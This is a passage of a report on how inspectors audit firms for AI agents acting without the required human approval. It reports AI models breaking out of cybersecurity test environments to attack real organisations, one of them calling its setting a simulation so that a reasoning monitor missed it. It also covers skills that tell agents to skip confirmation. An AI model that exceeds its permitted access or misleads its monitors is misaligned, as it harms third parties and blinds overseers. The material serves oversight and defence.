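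The person may also have read the terms carefully and still been misled. Aviv and colleagues point out that AP2 protects a mandate after signing, but not the product data and messages that shaped it. They conclude that if someone has manipulated that information, valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

*RAILS* (2026) gives an example in which an agent had the authority to make a purchase but bought a product that didn't meet the required specification. The merchant was approved, the price was below the $60 ceiling, and the Verifiable Intent credentials passed every check. For the manufacturer, that would be a purchasing problem rather than evidence that the agent had exceeded its autonomy limit.

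### Stored cards

An agent can avoid all these protocols by paying with a stored card as the cardholder would. If it orders through a web shop account where the buyer has saved the company card, the card network sees an ordinary online purchase. There is no mandate to inspect, which isn't suspicious because most purchases don't have one.

The bank may ask the cardholder to confirm the payment on a phone. European rules on strong customer authentication generally require the confirmation for an online payment to cover the specific amount and payee, so it is similar to per-action approval. But the rules exempt some payments, including some small ones and those to payees the cardholder has marked as trusted. The inspector should ask the bank which payments the cardholder confirmed and which went through under an exemption.

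The manufacturer can make these payments easier to check by giving the agent its own card number, with a ceiling that the card issuer enforces. The agent's purchases then appear separately on the statement, and a €14,200 payment fails even if the firm's gateway is broken. This works well against error and carelessness, but a firm that wants to deceive the inspector could still let the agent use an employee's card, so the inspector has to check the company's other cards too.

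### Company accounts and bank transfers

Businesses usually pay large invoices by bank transfer, while AP2's first versions focus on cards. Its documentation lists real-time bank transfers among future plans. Until AP2 supports them, the best evidence is usually the bank's record of who released each payment. If the account requires two people to approve a transfer, the bank can identify which two logins were used to approve it and when.

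That record may be less precise than it looks. Accounting software often sends the bank one file containing dozens of transfers, and a manager releases the whole file at once. European rules also let some dedicated corporate payment systems skip strong customer authentication, so a file may reach the bank without any individual confirming it there. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes that when a payment file needs two approvers, both must approve the same hash before the system releases anything. This would prevent someone from adding a transfer after the first approval, but it wouldn't show that either approver had checked every line.

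The timing of a payment can also mislead the inspector. If the agent orders parts on 12 March with 30 days' credit, the money leaves the account on 11 April. The finance manager might approve the transfer that morning, and the bank's record would show approval before payment. But the manufacturer's rule requires consent before the agent commits the firm to pay, so her approval would be a month late. The inspector has to compare the approval date with the supplier's order date.

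### Stablecoin payments

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer tries to keep its value equal to a currency such as the dollar. Whoever holds a wallet's private key can normally send the tokens without asking a bank. On a public blockchain, anyone can see the amount, the time and the two wallet addresses, but not the owners' names or whether a person or an agent used the key.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes designs that enforce spending limits in a contract on the blockchain, in the wallet, or through an allowance, which is a standing approval for the agent to transfer tokens up to a set amount. On a public blockchain, an inspector who knows the address can look up the allowance without the firm's help.

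Finding that address is the difficult part if the firm hides it. The manufacturer probably bought the tokens with ordinary money, so a transfer from its bank account to a cryptocurrency exchange is a useful lead. The exchange may know where the tokens went next.

Developers are working on better ways to link wallets to people. AP2 has a sample stablecoin purchase. In October, the stablecoin issuer Circle and the identity company Proof announced a demonstration that combined identity and payment protocols, according to PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026).

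### Actions without a payment

Payment companies cannot see many of the actions a firm might restrict. If an agent emails a technical drawing to the wrong supplier or deletes a folder, there is no payment for them to see. If it changes a supplier's bank details without permission, the bank may see nothing until the firm pays the next invoice into the new account.

AP2's documentation suggests that other services could use its authorisation method to demand proof of authority before letting an agent act. This could work for a code host that wants a signed mandate before an agent publishes software. It is less promising for the drawing, because a supplier that receives a competitor's drawing by email has little reason to refuse it. A merchant does have a reason to check a mandate, since it wants to be paid and to avoid a dispute.

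## Auditing a firm that may hide autonomous operation

The bank, the web shop and the model provider each hold part of the evidence about March, and the manufacturer holds the rest. To put it together, the inspector works through six steps:

1. List every agent the firm runs, including any it has not declared.
2. Inspect the settings that determine when each agent stops for approval.
3. Sample logged actions and check each one against the limit.
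4. Reconcile the log with outside records.
5. Interview staff.
6. Follow up every discrepancy until evidence from outside the firm confirms an explanation.

Before announcing the audit, the inspector should ask the outside parties to preserve their data. On the first day, the inspector should take a dated copy of the firm's settings, because an administrator can change them in seconds. Interviews come late, when the inspector can ask about specific records, because it's harder to give a vague answer about one order at 02:10 on a Sunday than about company policy.

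### Finding the agents

The inspector starts with the firm's own inventory of agents. For each agent, it should list the person responsible, the model, the accounts the agent can use, the limit that applies and where the log is kept. The inspector then looks for agents missing from the inventory. Expense claims may include subscriptions to AI services, and the firm's network records may show connections to model providers that no listed agent uses. The firm's bank and suppliers can list every login on its accounts.

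Auditors can also use two separate searches to estimate roughly how many agents both missed. Suppose they find 12 agents in network records and 10 in expense claims, with 6 appearing in both, for a total of 16 different agents. Since the network records contain 6 of the 10 agents found through expenses, they seem to cover about 60% of all agents. If 12 agents are 60% of the total, the firm has about 20, so about four are still missing.

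This calculation assumes that being missed by one search doesn't make an agent more likely to be missed by the other. Both searches miss an agent that someone pays for privately and runs at home, so the estimate of 20 is probably too low.

There is little good evidence on how common undeclared agents are. No survey of a representative sample of companies appears to have counted them. An ordinary questionnaire would probably undercount them, because employees would have to admit to something their employer may have forbidden.

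Code-hosting sites provide some indirect evidence. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 accepted changes that AI agents had proposed to established public software projects in May and June 2026. In 44.3% of cases, no person other than the author had reviewed the change on the site. These changes didn't necessarily break a rule, since many projects don't require a second reviewer, and the developer who started the agent may have read the code before accepting it.

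The same data show why agents are hard to count from outside. Some coding agents work under the developer's own name and leave no public trace. Amplifying therefore warns that an agent's absence from the figures doesn't mean few people use it. The same problem arises on a company's code host when an employee's agent uses the employee's account.

### Settings that skip approval

Once the inspector has a list of agents, the inspector next checks whether each one was set to stop for approval. Many coding agents are not. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approves shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

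Most of these rules are very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command, while another 43% pre-approved general-purpose tools such as Python. Pre-approving Python allows almost anything, because the agent can, for example, write and run a program that deletes a folder.

These figures show that an inspector can't assume an approval step was on just because the product has one. They don't measure how many companies broke a rule, because they include people working on private projects, and bypassing checks on a disposable test machine can be sensible. Anthropic also published them to support its decision to replace most permission prompts with an automated check.

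A settings file can make an agent look more or less autonomous than it was. When the automated check is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest pre-approvals but leaves them in the file, so a rule that looks alarming may have had no effect. A file without such rules does not show that the agent was restricted, because the user may have started a session in bypass mode. Administrators can set a default mode for the whole organisation, but users can normally switch modes with a keyboard shortcut. The inspector therefore needs the mode of each session as well as the file.

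### Instructions that loosen oversight

An agent may also get instructions from a skill, a reusable package of written guidance that it loads for relevant tasks. A skill for the purchasing agent might explain how to compare suppliers' offers. If the skill also contained the line "place the order without asking", the agent might stop checking with the buyer.

*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) analysed 1.53 million English-language skills from public code repositories. About one in seventeen, or 88,000 skills, contained at least one instruction that loosens human oversight. The most common were options that suppress permission prompts, instructions to skip confirmation, and instructions not to stop. In a hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally, and the rest applied only in particular situations, such as automated tests.

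Instructions that tighten oversight were 2.7 times as common in that sample as instructions that loosen it. The figure of one in seventeen is probably too low, because the researchers searched for particular phrases, which they estimate caught only about a third of all loosening instructions. That estimate is very uncertain.

A firm may offer a clean report from a skill scanner as evidence that its skills are safe. Sanko and Tian tested two scanners, from Cisco and Nvidia. The better one caught at most 46% of instructions that loosen human oversight, and nearly three quarters of its warnings were wrong. It often flagged safeguards such as "never overwrite silently". Both scanners look mainly for malicious content, which most loosening instructions don't contain. When the researchers asked the same language model about human oversight instead, it caught 61%, and 71% of its warnings were correct.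 The inspector could ask a similar question to find suspicious lines and then read them.

The effect of an instruction that loosens an agent's limits depends on how those limits are enforced. The manufacturer's gateway holds any payment above the limit, whatever the agent has read. But if the only safeguard is a sentence in the agent's prompt, a skill can contradict it. The study covers what skills contain, not how agents respond to them, so the inspector should load the skill in a test system and check whether the agent still asks for approval.

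### Convenience or deceit

A loosened setting is weak evidence that a firm meant to deceive. A firm that installed 40 skills at random would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one with a loosening instruction. Sanko and Tian describe such instructions as a convenience rather than an attack. Engineers also switch off prompts because they are tired of them. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted the automated check because its engineers were starting to bypass permissions entirely.

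People's actions before and after the change reveal more. Suppose an administrator re-enabled the approval step the day after the inspector announced the visit, then disabled it again a week later. That would be hard to explain as convenience. Signed approvals for payments the agent made while its permission checks were off would be equally hard to explain that way, as would a message asking a buyer to keep an agent off the inventory.

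An unapproved payment of €14,200 breaks the rule whatever the motive, but evidence of deceit should change the rest of the audit. The inspector can accept a careless firm's explanation of how its log works and test it later, but should check any record that a deceitful firm's staff could have edited against evidence from outside the firm.

### How many actions to sample

The manufacturer made forty restricted payments in March, so the inspector can check all of them. At a firm with 12,000 restricted actions a month, the inspector would have to check a sample.

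Let f be the share of actions that break the rule. One randomly chosen action complies with probability 1 − f, and n randomly chosen actions all comply with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − f)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

To have a 95% chance of including at least one violation in a random sample, an inspector needs 299 actions if the violation rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. The required sample size is about 3 divided by the violation rate.

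If all 299 sampled actions comply, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the 12,000 logged actions broke the rule. That could still be more than a hundred violations, so a clean sample doesn't show that the firm always complied.

The inspector must choose the sample at random, without help from the firm. The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every violation in the sample. If half go unnoticed, for example because the approvals look genuine, the rate of detectable violations falls from 1% to 0.5% and the required sample doubles to 598. The inspector can find problems sooner by taking a separate sample of riskier actions, such as orders placed at night or while the usual approver was on holiday. The inspector should report those results separately, because they don't represent the whole month.

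Sampling a firm's log cannot reveal actions that the firm never logged. Suppose a firm logs 3,000 restricted actions, all properly approved, and leaves out 30 unapproved ones. The true violation rate is 30 out of 3,030, or about 1%. At that rate, a random sample of 299 actions would have about a 95% chance of including a violation if it were drawn from all 3,030. But the inspector can draw only from the log, so the chance is zero, even if they read all 3,000 entries.

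An inspector can check for actions missing from the firm's log by drawing a sample from other organizations' records. For example, the inspector can pick 299 orders at random from the suppliers' lists and look for each one in the log. If 1% of the orders on those lists are missing from the log, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing order. This check can't detect missing entries for actions that no outsider recorded, such as deleting a file on the firm's own server.

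### Reconciling three records

Suppose the inspector asks how many orders the agent placed with one supplier in March. The firm's log contains 120 order requests. The model provider counted 131 tool calls to place an order, and the supplier's web shop recorded 121 orders from the agent's account.

The inspector matches the entries individually by time, amount and order number, and finds that seven of the shop's orders are missing from the firm's log and six requests in the log never became orders. These discrepancies almost cancel out, so the firm's total and the shop's differ by only one, which could falsely reassure an inspector who compared only the totals.

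| Where the entry appears | Number | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three records | 112 | Normal orders | Someone faked an approval | Check the signed approval for each order that needed one |
| Firm and model provider | 6 | The gateway refused the request, or the part was out of stock | The agent placed the order through another account | Find the refusal or error message; ask the shop for other orders to the same delivery address |
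| Model provider only | 9 | The harness rejected a faulty tool call without logging it, or a test system used the same customer account | The agent ordered from a different supplier and someone deleted the entry | Read the tool calls, if the provider or firm still has them; search the bank statement for matching payments |
| Model provider and shop | 4 | The logging program failed | The agent bypassed the gateway, or someone deleted the entries | Compare the log with the codes lodged outside the firm; look for gaps in the sequence numbers |
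| Shop only | 3 | A buyer used the agent's account by hand | An undeclared agent with a different model placed the orders | Ask the shop for login times and internet addresses; compare them with the duty roster |
| Firm and shop | 2 | The provider's clock put the calls in February, or the firm used a backup model | The firm used another model to keep the calls out of the provider's records | Extend the comparison by a day at each end; ask for contracts with other providers |

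The inspector should start with the seven orders missing from the firm's log, because each committed the firm to pay. Suppose four of them were placed on 12 March, during the 25 minutes when the gateway's server was down. The outage explains why those four weren't logged, but the agent should have had no route to the shop without the gateway, so the inspector needs to find out who gave it one.

Leaving an order out of the log can also hide another order's breach. If the log omits a €6,000 order placed on 12 March, the running total for that supplier is €6,000 too low for the next 30 days. A €7,000 order on 20 March would then appear to be within the €10,000 limit, although the true total was at least €13,000.

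The sizes of the missing orders may help the inspector tell a fault from deliberate concealment. Suppose one in ten of the agent's orders exceeds €10,000, but five of the seven missing ones do. If a random fault had removed seven orders regardless of size, five or more of them would be large only about once in 5,700 times. The pattern is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but it doesn't prove deceit, because a software error might affect only large orders, for instance when an approval message fails to arrive. The inspector can check for such an error by testing the software with a large dummy order.

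### Interviewing staff

By this stage the inspector can ask the buyer whether she placed the three orders that appear only in the shop's records, and ask the engineer who maintains the gateway what happened on 12 March. The inspector should interview them separately and without their managers. It also helps to have the buyer show how she would get an urgent part at ten in the evening, when no approver answers, because this may reveal a shortcut that nobody has written down.

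Employees may be reluctant to admit that they use an undeclared agent. Randomised response can protect them. Each employee privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails answer truthfully whether they have used an undeclared agent for work, so nobody can tell whether a given "yes" is an admission. If 112 of 200 employees (56%) answer "yes", the estimated share who used an undeclared agent is 2 × 56% − 100% = 12%.

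This privacy makes the estimate less precise. The 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 26%. With 2,000 employees, the margin would be about four points, so the method suits a large company or an industry-wide survey better than a single plant.

An employee who comes forward can be far more useful, especially where outside records are missing. For example, a colleague may have seen an administrator delete log entries, which bank records wouldn't show. The inspector should treat such a report as a lead and look for supporting evidence, since the employee may have misunderstood or have a grievance.

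Firms can discourage reports through confidentiality agreements or the threat of dismissal. The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But the manufacturer's €10,000 limit is a company policy, so a report about it might not be protected. The firm should promise in writing that staff may show the inspector confidential material and that nobody will punish them for it.

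### How the 2026 test incidents came to light

Even a complete record is of little use until somebody reads it. Several AI companies learned this in 2026, when their models entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. A configuration mistake gave the test environments, supplied by the testing company Irregular, internet access they should not have had, and the models attacked real organisations.

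The discoveries began when Hugging Face detected an AI agent in its systems. It reported the intrusion later that week, on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a different test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

That disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic informed Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

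Meta told Gizmodo that it learned of its own incident only when Irregular notified it. The news site The Information reported the story first, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), and Meta confirmed it on 5 August.

Google's case took longer to become public. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) dates the intrusions to May and reports that Irregular said it notified all the affected AI companies in late July. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the intrusions publicly at that time. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 18 September. Google says it made sure the three organisations knew.

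| Case | When it happened | How the AI company found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April 2026 onwards | Its own review, 24 July | Anthropic's announcement, 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Its own further search, August | Anthropic's follow-up report, September |
| Meta | Date unclear | Notice from Irregular | Press report, confirmed by Meta on 5 August |
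| Google | May 2026 | Notice from Irregular, late July | Press report, 18 September |

Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents and about seven months to find the fourth. Google learned of its case after two to three months, and the public learned of it after about four. Both companies had large security teams, and Anthropic had the evidence in its own transcripts throughout.

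The incidents are useful to an inspector as evidence of how long unauthorised actions can go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding them. They aren't examples of firms evading an approval rule. The companies had instructed the models to attack something, and Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet connection.

Anthropic's review also shows the limits of sampling. It covered 141,006 test runs, and only six involved the three incidents. A random sample of 299 runs would have had about a 1% chance of including any of those six. Even the full review missed the fourth incident, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. It found these while collecting material for an outside investigator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no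 further cases of similar severity.

If an inspector uses an AI model to read a firm's logs, the agent's own statements in those logs may also mislead the reviewing model. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and the monitors missed the most worrying incident. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. For the purchasing agent, the reviewing model should judge the tool calls and their results, and check for the signed approval rather than rely on the agent's note that finance has approved an order.

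Staff may fail to act on a problem even after they notice it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on duty decided that the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. The inspector should therefore pick some past alerts and check who read each one, what that person decided and why.

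An inspector should also ask for the time from an agent's action to its discovery, as well as the time from discovery to containment. The UK's AI Security Institute said that it contained an incident in its own tests within roughly an hour of discovery, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). The institute described the agents' activity as "sustained", and the hour doesn't include the time they were active before anyone noticed.

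### Following up a discrepancy

A letter to Meta from the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) is a good model for the questions to ask. She requested a time-stamped account from the first unauthorised action to the repair, including when Meta detected the problem and when it told the affected organisation. She also asked for complete transcripts, the names of those allowed to approve weaker safeguards, and any earlier undisclosed incidents. Meta had a month to reply.

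For the four orders of 12 March, the inspector would ask the manufacturer:

- When did the agent place each order, and when did anyone at the firm first learn that it was missing from the log?
- Who stopped the gateway's server, who could authorise that, and what route did the agent use while it was down?
- Has the agent ordered anything during other outages, and if so, why did the firm not report it?
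- What has the firm changed since, and on what date?

The inspector then compares the firm's answers with the outside records. If the firm says the server failed by itself but the cloud provider's log shows that an administrator stopped it, the inspector has a second, more serious discrepancy.

A firm's first explanation may be wrong even if it is honest. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after further experiments, Anthropic had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its earlier claims were too strong. An inspector can accept a preliminary explanation but should keep the case open until someone has tested it.

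If an explanation can't be tested because the records no longer exist, the inspector should report the order as unresolved. The rule can go further and treat a missing approval record as a breach, because otherwise a firm could improve its result by deleting evidence. The manufacturer's rule in effect does this by requiring the firm to keep every record for three years.

### Independence and access

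The test incidents also illustrate why the auditor should not have built the system being audited. Irregular supplied the faulty environments, investigated what had happened and notified its customers. Its cooperation was valuable, and Anthropic says the two companies worked closely together. But Irregular had a commercial interest in how serious the mistake appeared. For the same reason, the vendor of the manufacturer's approval gateway can help an inspector understand the log but shouldn't certify it.

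Payment is a harder problem, since the audited firm usually pays its auditor and can choose a more lenient one next year. A regulator could reduce the pressure to be lenient by choosing the auditor and billing the firm. Whoever pays, the auditor should select the sample and obtain records directly from the bank, suppliers and model provider, because a bank statement supplied by the manufacturer's finance department is only as reliable as that department.

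Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows roughly what good access involves. METR is investigating all four incidents. Anthropic says METR can examine transcripts from outside the period when they occurred and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Both terms would help the manufacturer's inspector, because a firm that chooses the period can leave out the worst week, and staff who fear breaking a confidentiality agreement may say very little.

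The agreement's weakness is that it initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, but a firm with something to hide could let such an agreement expire. An audit clause in a contract or law should let the auditor continue until the open questions are settled, perhaps with a regulator to decide disputes.

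## Verification across borders

An audit clause that a German regulator can enforce may be of little use if the agent's records are in another country. Suppose the manufacturer, a German company, has a subsidiary in Singapore that runs a second agent. This agent uses a model hosted in the United States to book repairs and charge customers for them. Group policy requires a service manager in Singapore to approve any charge above €10,000 beforehand. On 12 March the agent charges a factory in Lyon €14,200 for a repair that the factory says it never ordered.

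| Country | Evidence there | Who can demand it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (parent company) | Group policy, audit reports, any copy of the subsidiary's log | German courts and regulators |
| United States (model) | The tool call and its time, if the provider kept them | US courts and agencies |
| Singapore (subsidiary) | Approval records, action log, settings, the service managers themselves | Singapore's authorities, and the parent as owner |
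| France (customer) | The invoice, messages to the customer, the bank's record of the payment | French courts and regulators |

The customer and its bank can prove that the charge happened, but only the records in Singapore can show whether a manager approved it. French and German authorities have no direct power there.

Even the model's location can be uncertain. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a request may come from one country, go to a provider headquartered in a second, and run in a data centre in a third on chips from a company in a fourth. Providers let customers choose a region, but their routing records don't prove where the chips are.

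*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* discusses checking a chip's location by having trusted servers at known places measure how quickly it answers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after four milliseconds, the signal took at most two in each direction, so the chip is no more than 400 km away. The operator can delay an answer but can't speed it up. This check could confirm that a model runs in the declared country, provided the answer comes from the chip being checked.

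### Which country's rule applies

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists several possible tests for which law applies: where the AI system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is, and where the people it affects are. The first test is ambiguous for the charge in Lyon, because the agent's software runs in Singapore but its action takes effect in France. The second points to the United States if the relevant server is the one running the model. The third points to Singapore, or to Germany if the parent counts as the deployer, and the fourth points to France.

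Several of these laws can apply at once. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026), a paper on financial surveillance, notes that banks operating internationally already must comply with several regimes. The laws may also require evidence at different times. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that the EU regulates an AI system as a product and checks it before sale, while the United States mostly acts against harmful conduct after it occurs. An inspector in Europe may therefore find a file compiled before any charge was brought, while a US agency may have to assemble one after a complaint.

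The same paper suggests starting from a list of the agent's external actions and the rules each one triggers. This would suit the manufacturer, which could then apply the strictest approval requirement to each action in every country. The €10,000 limit comes from group policy, so it covers all four countries, but no public authority has to enforce it.

### Legal routes to evidence abroad

A French prosecutor who suspects fraud has more options for getting evidence from abroad than an auditor does. The traditional option is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect evidence under its own law. Within the EU, prosecutors have mainly used the European Investigation Order, according to Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2025).

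Since 18 August 2026, judicial authorities in the EU can also send orders directly to service providers, such as cloud companies, in other member states. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) explains that where a provider stores the data is not decisive, and that providers that fail to comply risk a penalty of up to 2% of their worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *E-evidence* page compares how long these routes take. The last column below assumes that the prosecutor's request arrives on 1 April.

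| Route | Time | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| European Production Order, emergency | 8 hours | 1 April |
| European Production Order, normal | 10 days | 11 April |
| European Investigation Order | Up to 120 days | By 30 July |
| Mutual legal assistance | 10 months on average | About 1 February of the next year |

A model provider that deletes text after 30 days would delete the record of 12 March on 11 April, the last day for answering a normal production order. The average answer through mutual legal assistance would come almost ten months too late. The prosecutor can avoid this by first sending a preservation order, which makes the provider keep the data while the slower request proceeds. But the law firm Bird & Bird notes that the new rules cover only evidence a provider has already stored. If the subsidiary has a zero data retention agreement, the model provider may have nothing to preserve.

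The law firm Reed Smith explains that these orders serve criminal proceedings. A payment that only breaks company policy isn't a crime, so the manufacturer's auditor can't use them. For content such as prompts, the suspected offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The rules also exclude financial services, so the prosecutor needs another way to get a foreign bank's records. It is less clear whether the rules cover a company that only supplies a language model, because they cover many online services only if storing data is a defining part of the service.

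A week before the system launched, ComplexDiscovery reported that most member states had not finished writing the companion directive into national law. Conflicts with US law were also unresolved, so an American provider could receive a valid order from France for content that US law forbids it to disclose. The EU and the United States began negotiating an agreement in September 2019, and the Council of the EU's *Better access to e-evidence to fight crime* describes the talks as continuing. It says that US providers currently answer European police either voluntarily or through mutual legal assistance.

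Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data directly from a US provider that controls it, even if the provider stores it abroad. If the subsidiary keeps its log with an American cloud company, a US prosecutor might therefore obtain it sooner than a French one could.

A regulator without criminal powers can ask its foreign counterpart to collect the records, an approach called supervisory cooperation. This works best if both countries regulate the activity and have agreed to share information. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026. Only seven had fairly stable arrangements for sharing information about AI risks and cases across borders and holding joint exercises. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for recognising each other's certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing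 rules abroad, and about a third had them for managing agents' permissions and tracing responsibility. Thirteen of the 24 were high-income countries, which scored better overall, so these arrangements are probably rarer worldwide.

For the manufacturer, a contract is quicker than any of these routes. The parent can require the subsidiary to send a copy of every approval record to Germany on the same day. The inspector can then ask the parent for the record of 12 March without involving Singapore's authorities. The copy also makes later changes to the original in Singapore easier to detect, although it could omit the same entries as the original.

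### Data protection, localisation and secrecy

The law may prevent a firm from sending its records abroad even if it is willing to. A log of repairs contains the names of customers and employees, and EU data protection law restricts transfers of such data to other countries. A foreign court's order doesn't by itself justify the transfer. Localisation rules can also restrict transfers by requiring firms to store certain data within the country. China's Data Security Law forbids firms to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Bank secrecy and trade secret laws can prevent firms from sharing other records.

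A dishonest firm can use these laws as an excuse to withhold records, so the inspector should ask which provision applies to each field. A customer's name may be protected while the amount, the time and the hash of the approval are not. The subsidiary could replace each name with a code and keep the key in Singapore. If the log can't leave the country at all, an auditor there could check it and report only how many charges exceeded €10,000 and how many of those had a valid approval. The German inspector would then depend on that auditor's honesty and skill, so mutual recognition of auditors would be useful.

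### What works without the operator

The methods in this table differ mainly in how much they depend on people and institutions abroad.

| Means | What it needs from abroad | What remains if the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs and approval records | The operator's cooperation, or a local court order | Hashes lodged elsewhere, which can expose later edits if the log ever appears |
| Seeded tests and interviews | The operator's help and access to its staff | Former employees who are willing to talk |
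| Agent identifiers | A shared standard, and a foreign body that will trace the owner | The company whose infrastructure signed the request |
| Model and cloud records | A legal order or the customer's consent | Whatever the provider still stores |
| Conditions set by service providers | Nothing, except evidence they can check | The service provider can refuse the action |
| Conditions set by payment providers | Nothing, if the payer's own bank sets them | The bank can refuse or pause the payment |

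Service and payment providers are in the strongest position because they can act where the agent's action takes effect. The factory in Lyon could reject any invoice above €10,000 that lacks a signed approval from a listed service manager, whether the agent ran in Singapore or on a laptop somewhere else. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* lists conditions for market participation, alongside legislation and enforcement, among the recognised ways regulation crosses borders. Ansari cites research suggesting that many countries have little computing power to regulate and can influence AI mainly where people use it. For those countries, such conditions may be the only practical tool.

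The factory still has to know which signatures to trust, because the subsidiary could add a false key to the list of managers it supplies. The factory's bank could ask the factory to confirm the payment, but this would prove only the factory's consent, not the service manager's. Small customers may also lack the bargaining power to demand signed approvals, although a law could require them for everyone. Such a law could become a trade barrier if foreign firms can't obtain the accepted credentials.

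### When identities stop at the border

China has built a national identity system for agents, and its design illustrates how hard it would be to trace an agent from abroad. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. Some of them helped to build it, and it was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The system hides the owner's name from the companies that deal with an agent. The State Information Center can link the agent to a coded reference, and the Ministry of Public Security can link that reference to a person. To identify the owner, a legal authority has to compel first the Center and then the Ministry.

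If an agent registered in this system had charged the factory in Lyon, the French prosecutor would need a Chinese authority to make both requests. Agent identities don't carry over from one country to another, and no mutual recognition agreements for them exist, according to He and colleagues. They also argue that countries with a strong rule of law must refuse tracing requests from countries without comparable safeguards, and predict that the market for agents will split between these two groups. The prediction is untested, but it's a reason not to rely on foreign identifiers for evidence.

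A successful trace can also lead to the wrong person, because someone may pay or pressure another person to register an agent. The Chinese system checks identity once per person, not once per agent, so a single recruit can register any number of agents. Mutual recognition would help the prosecutor find the registered owner, but that owner may know nothing about the charge or its approval.

### Moving the agent abroad

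A firm could avoid an approval rule by moving its agent to a country without one. Ansari considers domestic rules broad but limited by territory, because they reach foreign providers only if those providers sell or operate in the country, and because a determined firm can relocate its use of a model instead of complying. Nobody appears to have counted how many firms have moved agents to avoid such rules.

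If the manufacturer transferred the repair agent from Singapore to a country that ignores foreign requests, the inspector would lose access to the log and the service managers. A rule that follows the parent or the customer would still apply, because the parent would still be in Germany and the customer and its bank would still be in France. The firm could escape more completely by selling the business to an unrelated company abroad, but it would then give up the profits.

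Governments may also keep some control over companies that move abroad. Manus, an AI agent company, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. China Policy reports that Chinese authorities blocked a foreign takeover of the company in April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. The case concerned ownership rather than access to records.

An open-weight model on foreign hardware is the hardest case to verify, since there is no model provider to ask. Some networks split a single request among computers in several countries, so each computer holds only a fragment. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing the use of AI models against different opponents. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, Ansari rated seventeen inadequate and three partly effective: proof from secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on tool calls, and limits on the number of requests. These ratings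 are largely one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked how technically ready seven of the methods were and agreed exactly on five.

The manufacturer lacks a state's resources but could still run a small model on its own machine abroad. The inspector would then have to rely on the parent, the customer and the bank again.

### The comparison with financial identity checks

Ansari considers international rules against money laundering the closest of three comparisons for governing the use of AI models. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions under standards that have developed over more than thirty years and now cover more than 200 jurisdictions. Governments assess one another's systems, and national financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group. Ansari argues that the regime has survived cross-border evasion only because of this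 coordination.

The comparison supports placing checks with intermediaries such as banks and web shops. But the number of jurisdictions only measures how far the rules have spread, and Ansari gives no figure for how much crime they prevent. Banks also mainly check who the customer is and where money comes from. They don't normally check whether the right employee at a customer's company approved a payment, so governments would have to add that task.

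Ansari also draws a comparison with aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate institutions and reporting is kept apart from liability. This could help with operators abroad, since the subsidiary may be more willing to report an unapproved charge to an investigator who can't fine it than to a foreign regulator who can. A further comparison, with the monitoring of medicines after their release, suggests that regulators should run the reporting system themselves instead of leaving it to the companies.

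### What verification of AI treaties could show

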